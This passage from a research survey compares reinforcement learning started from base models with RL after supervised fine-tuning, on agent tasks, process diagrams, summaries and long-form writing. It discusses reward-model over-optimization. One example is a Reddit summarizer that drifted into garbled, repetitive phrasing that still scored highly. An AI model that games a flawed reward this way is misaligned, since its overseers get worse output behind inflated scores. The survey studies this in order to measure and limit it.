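| WebShop | Qwen 7B | 0.8 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 |
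| WebShop | Llama 8B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| SearchQA | Llama 3B | 21.1 | 29.7 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| SearchQA | Qwen 7B | 28.8 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 48.6 |

On ALFWorld, reinforcement learning cut gaps of 55 to 70 points down to 10 to 14. The weaker policy was really catching up, because the gap also narrowed when measured in odds, which doesn't have to happen as both policies approach 100%. Before training, Qwen's odds of success were about 21 times as high with demonstrations as without them. Afterward they were about 3 times as high.

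On WebShop, the two Llama models barely learned without demonstrations, and the gap grew to almost 80 points. This is a clear case of the search problem, since neither model had completed a purchase correctly before training. Qwen started with a success rate of only 0.8% and reached 64.8%. WebShop also gives partial credit for purchases that meet some of the requirements, which makes the differences between the starting models easier to see. Before training, the 8B Llama model scored 0, the 3B Llama model 1.3 and Qwen 4.4, and they finished in the same order. The result suggests that a little initial success can help a great deal, though three models are too few to establish a threshold.

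The gap nearly vanished for Qwen on SearchQA, where the averages were 48.0 and 48.6, but two of the four question sets had opposite results. On MuSiQue, which also supplied the training questions, the policy first trained on demonstrations led 47.7 to 40.1. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the policy trained without them led 50.9 to 42.7. So two policies can have similar overall scores and still be good at different things because of how they started.

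Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that a strong start is necessary. Their WebShop results with Llama support that conclusion, but their SearchQA results with Qwen do not. They also gave every policy the same number of steps, which favors the one that starts ahead. However, they describe training without demonstrations as unstable, so more steps might not have helped.

The kind of supervised training that came first also mattered. The researchers let some agents try actions other than the demonstrated one and see what happened. In one method, the agent learned to predict the results of such actions before it imitated the demonstrations. In the other, it wrote explanations of why the demonstrated action was better and learned from those. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B Llama model that had learned to predict results scored 11.3 points higher on WebShop than the one trained by ordinary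 imitation. After reinforcement learning, it still scored 10.9 points higher.

The model that scored higher before reinforcement learning did not always score higher afterward. For Qwen on WebShop, the agent trained on its own explanations started 6 points ahead of the one that predicted results and finished 1.6 points behind it. The final gap is small, but Kang and colleagues reported the same kind of reversal for mathematics. The starting model mattered more in the tool-use study by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, where reinforcement learning succeeded from only one of three supervised checkpoints.

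### From descriptions to diagrams

Turning descriptions of business processes into diagrams is more like summarization, because the model condenses a description. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to do this by writing the diagrams as structured text. Software scores each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities. *Syntactic* quality is how well it follows 16 rules of the notation, such as having a start and an end. *Pragmatic* quality is how easy its structure should be to understand. *Semantic* quality is how closely it matches a reference diagram of the same process.

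The researchers used the same 1,552 examples for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and ran reinforcement learning both with and without the supervised stage. The starting models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were again instruction-tuned versions. The reward was the average of the three scores, or −1 if the software could not read the diagram.

With this reward, Llama's syntactic score was 0.926 with the supervised stage and 0.664 without it, a gap of 0.262. For Qwen, the gap was 0.017, which is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the supervised stage is essential for Llama and largely redundant for Qwen.

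The researchers' other runs make the conclusion about Llama less certain. They programmed the same reward twice, to check that software details made no difference, and also tried rewards that put more weight on one quality. The table gives the syntactic score for three of these rewards, excluding unreadable diagrams, with the number of readable diagrams out of 105 in brackets.

| Reward | Llama, supervised start | Llama, no supervised stage | Qwen, supervised start | Qwen, no supervised stage |
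|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, first program | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) | 0.876 (101) | 0.895 (87) |
| Equal weights, second program | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) | 0.888 (101) | 0.875 (94) |
| More weight on semantic quality | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) | 0.816 (92) | 0.928 (96) |

The first two rows use mathematically identical rewards, yet Llama's gap is 0.030 in one and 0.262 in the other. Of the two runs without the supervised stage, one produced a few fairly good diagrams and the other produced many poor ones. If an unreadable diagram counts as zero, the supervised start scores higher in both rows, 0.84 to 0.31 and 0.90 to 0.56. But with more weight on semantic quality, the run without a supervised stage scores higher, 0.77 to 0.29. The supervised stage may well help Llama on average, but with one trained model per setting, chance could explain much of any single result.

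Qwen's results are more consistent. More of its diagrams were readable when it started from the supervised model, under five of the six rewards tested. Its readable diagrams matched the reference more closely without the supervised stage, also under five of the six. With the main reward, the difference in semantic quality was 0.032, which is small but well beyond chance. In the terms used for summaries, the supervised stage helped close the task gap but slightly widened the quality gap, and reinforcement learning did not undo either effect.

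### What fades and what stays

The performance gap closed furthest when the weaker starting model already succeeded sometimes and the reward clearly distinguished success from failure. With a good prompt, modern base models can probably write an acceptable ordinary summary reasonably often, which makes them more like Qwen on ALFWorld than Llama on WebShop. A long enough run with a good reward model should therefore bring a policy trained from a base model close in overall quality to one trained from a supervised model. For an unfamiliar format that the base model almost never produces, the gap could stay as wide as it did for Llama on WebShop.

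Differences in style will probably last longer than differences in quality. A reward model's score depends strongly on whether a summary is false, but it may barely depend on whether the summary quotes or paraphrases, or which of two equally important details comes first. Where a choice doesn't affect the score, training doesn't push the two policies together, and each keeps the style it started with.

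## Do results from mathematics carry over to summaries?

A policy that starts from a base model can catch up over a long run only if the reward stays accurate throughout. It does for mathematics problems with known answers, because a program can check the final answer as reliably at the end of training as at the start, however strange the reasoning before it. The best evidence for direct RL, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints, comes from such problems.

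A summary has no answer key, so its reward is usually a reward model's estimate of what labelers would prefer. That estimate is most reliable for summaries like the ones the labelers compared. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highest, including bad summaries that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *over-optimization*. Unlike in mathematics, the starting policy also helps determine which summaries the reward model scores reliably, because it usually writes many of the summaries that labelers compare.

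### What the Reddit reward models had seen

In the Reddit project, every summary that labelers compared came from a Reddit user, a supervised model, or a policy built on a supervised model through PPO or best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to that point.

By the third generation, only about 6% of the pairs included a summary from a PPO policy. That policy's KL divergence from its supervised starting point was just 1.8 *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms). The most heavily optimized summaries in the data were the best of 63 samples, which corresponds to 3.2 nats.

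The researchers then trained several policies against this reward model with different KL penalties, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization grew stronger, quality fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions. Eventually, higher scores corresponded to worse summaries.

One policy ended up 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts, including ones about gymnastics and an ex-girlfriend, used much the same phrases. They still gave a rough idea of each post, which may be why they scored well.

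For the final reward models, labelers also compared about 8,300 pairs written entirely by two PPO policies, which were 9.4 and 19 nats from their supervised start. The final policies were at similar distances, 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 for the 6.7-billion one. Policies at equal distances can still write different summaries, but the smaller final policy started from the same supervised model as those two. New comparisons can apparently extend the range in which scores are reliable. This should also work for a policy that starts from a base model, and Ziegler and colleagues collected labels this way for GPT-2.

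### Mistakes in the scores

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better. The table shows how often each model gave the better one a higher score.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
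| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The larger model almost always detected reversed roles, a subtle error that changes the meaning. But it preferred the doubled title 42% of the time, even though that fault is obvious to any reader. Supervised models probably rarely repeat a title, so labelers would have had few chances to rate that error poorly.

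The last row covers only posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller model usually rated the summary with the pointless question higher. Most of the training posts were about relationships, so the model had probably learned to give higher ratings to summaries that end with a question.

The reward models' preference for longer summaries may have a similar cause, since a longer summary is often better within the 48-token limit. The larger model matched people on edits that improved and lengthened a summary, choosing the edited version 89% of the time, and did worse than them only on edits that shortened one. Without a length limit, a policy could keep adding words long after they stopped improving the summary.

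However, these reward models also worked on summaries of news articles, as well as Reddit posts. On the news summaries, the larger one agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). The model that wrote those summaries had learned from human examples. So an unfamiliar subject seems to cause less trouble than an unfamiliar way of writing, and a base model that strays from the task is more likely to write in an unfamiliar way.

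### How over-optimization grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to label the data instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against those smaller models, and treated the large model's "gold" score as the true quality.

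With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly they erode (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). The starting policy scores zero. The score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times as far. Since divergence is $d^2$, the policy loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. If quality peaked at 20 nats, it would return to its starting level at about 148 nats.

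Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains lasted longer. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, although the larger policy started out better and gained less. A KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

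Random errors in the scores would not explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing outputs with higher scores still raises quality on average, by half as much as the scores rise. For quality to fall, the reward model has to be systematically wrong, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to policies moving beyond its training data.

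Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted this curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons, and examines how much divergence a given set of preference data allows.

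### The extra distance from a base model

Every policy in Gao and colleagues' experiments had been through two epochs of supervised fine-tuning, so they did not measure what happens when training starts from a base model. As a rough guide, if a share $p$ of a policy's summaries are acceptable, the smallest change that makes all of them acceptable has a divergence of $-\log p$. That is 3.9 nats for the invented 2% model and 0.9 nats for the invented 40% model.

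The weaker start adds only 3 nats, which is little compared with the 14 and 18 that the Reddit policies moved. If one summary in 100 million were acceptable, the minimum would be 18.4 nats, about as far as the smaller Reddit policy moved. PPO diverges by more than these minimums. Unreliable scores are therefore a weak objection to starting from a base model that already writes acceptable summaries fairly often, but a serious one if it almost never does.

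Collecting new labels during training would reduce the danger from either starting point. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final score by $\beta d\log k$. They assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added across rounds, and they did not test the calculation.

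### Direct RL with a learned reward

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran direct RL on open-ended requests such as writing an outline or planning meals. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 real user requests. The policy wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and an existing reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers.

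They also ran the same reinforcement learning after a supervised stage on about 6,000 responses written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures below are averages over three chat tests, one of which can give negative scores.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −28.7 | −20.8 |
| Supervised only | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Direct RL | 15.6 | 29.0 |
| Supervised, then RL | 35.4 | 34.7 |
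| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 10.1 | 23.1 |

A learned reward was enough to train a base model. Direct RL beat supervised fine-tuning alone on these tests, and it also beat the versions that Meta and Alibaba had tuned with far more data. Adding the supervised stage before RL raised the result by another 20 points for Llama but only 6 for Qwen, which had also depended less on demonstrations in mathematics.

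Direct RL scored lower than supervised fine-tuning alone on a creative writing test (49.0 vs. 75.1 for Llama and 54.0 vs. 69.5 for Qwen). The demonstrations for fine-tuning came from Gemini, a much stronger model than either, so the supervised stage also passed on some of Gemini's skill. Casual Reddit summaries would probably help less. Repeating the Llama experiment with demonstrations from GPT-4.1-mini gave similar results, so the benefit did not depend on Gemini in particular.

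The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the starting policy. When Bhaskar and colleagues used a weaker reward model after Llama's supervised stage, the chat average fell from 35.4 to 14.8, roughly the same loss as from leaving out the supervised stage. A stronger reward model raised the average to 39.0, but the score on a general knowledge test fell from 61.7 to 47.7.

### Long texts and medical answers

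Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, applied direct RL to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of thousands of words. They dropped the KL penalty and gave equal weight to three rewards. One came from a reward model trained on human preferences about writing, another checked the format and penalized repetition, and the third checked the length. If a text of length $\ell$ should be between $L_1$ and $L_2$ words long, with $L_{\max}$ as the limit, the length reward is

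$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}\ell/L_1 & \ell<L_1\\ 1 & L_1\le \ell\le L_2\\ (L_{\max}-\ell)/(L_{\max}-L_2) & \ell>L_2\end{cases}$$

With the Reddit range of 24 to 48 tokens and a maximum of 96, summaries of 12 and 72 tokens would each receive 0.5. Such a rule would also counteract a reward model's tendency to score longer summaries higher.

Supervised fine-tuning on existing long texts and chatbot conversations reached an Elo rating of 964, where a higher rating means more wins when the models' writing is compared. Direct RL reached 1221 when the model planned before writing but only 668 when it did not, so its advantage over supervised fine-tuning depended on planning. More pretraining on books, reports and papers raised the direct RL result to 1447, but about 1% of that text was reasoning from the earlier RL model, which amounts to a small set of demonstrations.

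Wu and colleagues' main comparison does not include a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The automatic judge behind the Elo ratings was Qwen2.5-72B, which they also used as the base for the writing reward model, so the judge and the reward model may share biases. Human raters also preferred the final model to two strong competitors, but the researchers did not ask them to compare it with the supervised version. For summaries, the biggest limitation is that the writing reward is not designed to cover detailed factual accuracy, so a policy could earn a high reward for a well-organized summary that gives the wrong price.

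*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared direct RL with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL in medicine. The models were trained on 20,000 examples and tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers. Direct RL scored 59.8, and supervised fine-tuning followed by RL scored 64.5. The paper's own method reached 67.2 without a separate supervised stage. It adds a teacher's answer to the policy's samples and gives extra weight to words to which the policy assigns low probability. Once one of the policy's answers scores at least as high as the teacher's, the method drops the teacher's answer.

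The researchers call this "RL-only", but it still learns from demonstrations. In one of their tests, the teacher's answers named a made-up medicine. Direct RL could not learn the name because it never appeared in the policy's samples. Summaries seldom have this problem because the facts are in the source text, though an unusual house style might be an exception.

### Rubrics and reference answers

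A reward can also come from a language model that checks an answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. For example, a summary might have to state the main event, include the writer's question and contain no invented facts. This makes part of the judgment more like checking a mathematical answer, although the model can still misread the text or the rubric can leave something out.

*ARES* (2026) uses rubric rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Base with no supervised stage. Its baselines include supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and answers, which helps separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. They do not include a supervised stage followed by the same reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative in which the judge scores each response from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer. A team with good human summaries could use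 them as reference answers for the reward without training the policy to reproduce them.

Combining several scores creates additional problems, even when software calculates the scores. In the process-diagram experiments, Rombach and colleagues found that equal weights worked best. Giving one quality more weight did not improve that quality and could make a model repeat a single poor template. Someone who rewards a summarizer for coverage, accuracy and length should therefore check the summaries as well as the total score.

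### Reinforcement learning on summaries

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) comes close to the missing test. It trains a model to summarize Reddit posts with three learned rewards, one of them for faithfulness. But it doesn't run the test, because it starts from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, not the base model.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning for summarizing several documents at once. One reward combined ROUGE, which measures overlap with the wording of human summaries, with a measure of topic agreement. Reinforcement learning with this reward did better than supervised fine-tuning on automatic measures of similarity and topic. With ROUGE as the only reward, reinforcement learning got a lower ROUGE score than supervised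 fine-tuning did, even though it was trained to raise that score.

*RASPER* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical notes, keeps the supervised stage and trains first on summaries written by a GPT model. *RASPER* argues that reinforcement learning can be unstable when it starts from an unadapted model, especially when outputs are long and rewards are rare or noisy. The concern is reasonable, but *RASPER* supports it by citing the InstructGPT paper, which lists no run that tests it.

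No one appears to have published a comparison of summaries from a current base model trained directly with RL and from the same model given supervised fine-tuning before the same RL. The closest is still Ziegler and colleagues' work with GPT-2, where the two policies also had different reward models.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment would need to vary the starting policy and the reward model separately. A team could take a recent base model whose pretraining data is public and fine-tune a copy on human-written summaries. Labelers would compare summaries from the base model, prompted with a few examples, and the team would train one reward model on their choices. The team would train a second reward model on the same number of comparisons between summaries from the fine-tuned copy. Both reward models should start from the base model, so that only their data differs.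 The team would then train the base model and the fine-tuned copy against each reward model, which gives four combinations.

Several runs of each combination would show how much results vary by chance. The team should save checkpoints throughout and have new labelers judge their summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. Because the reward models' scores may be wrong, only the labelers' judgments can show where quality peaks. Labelers should rate coverage and accuracy separately, and the analysis should adjust for summary length. With 1,000 independent comparisons between two policies, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a 55% preference for one policy would be unlikely to arise by chance.

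If starting reinforcement learning from the base model gives worse results with both reward models, the supervised stage probably helps the policy itself. If the results are worse only with the reward model trained on base-model summaries, the supervised stage mainly helps by providing better comparisons, which a team could get from another source. If both starting points work equally well with either reward model, a good prompt may be enough.

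Another pair of runs, with new labels collected at regular intervals, would show whether any remaining gap closes once the reward model is trained on each policy's latest summaries. To keep the human effort equal, the team should count the hours spent writing demonstrations and spend that many extra hours labeling comparisons for the run that starts from the base model.
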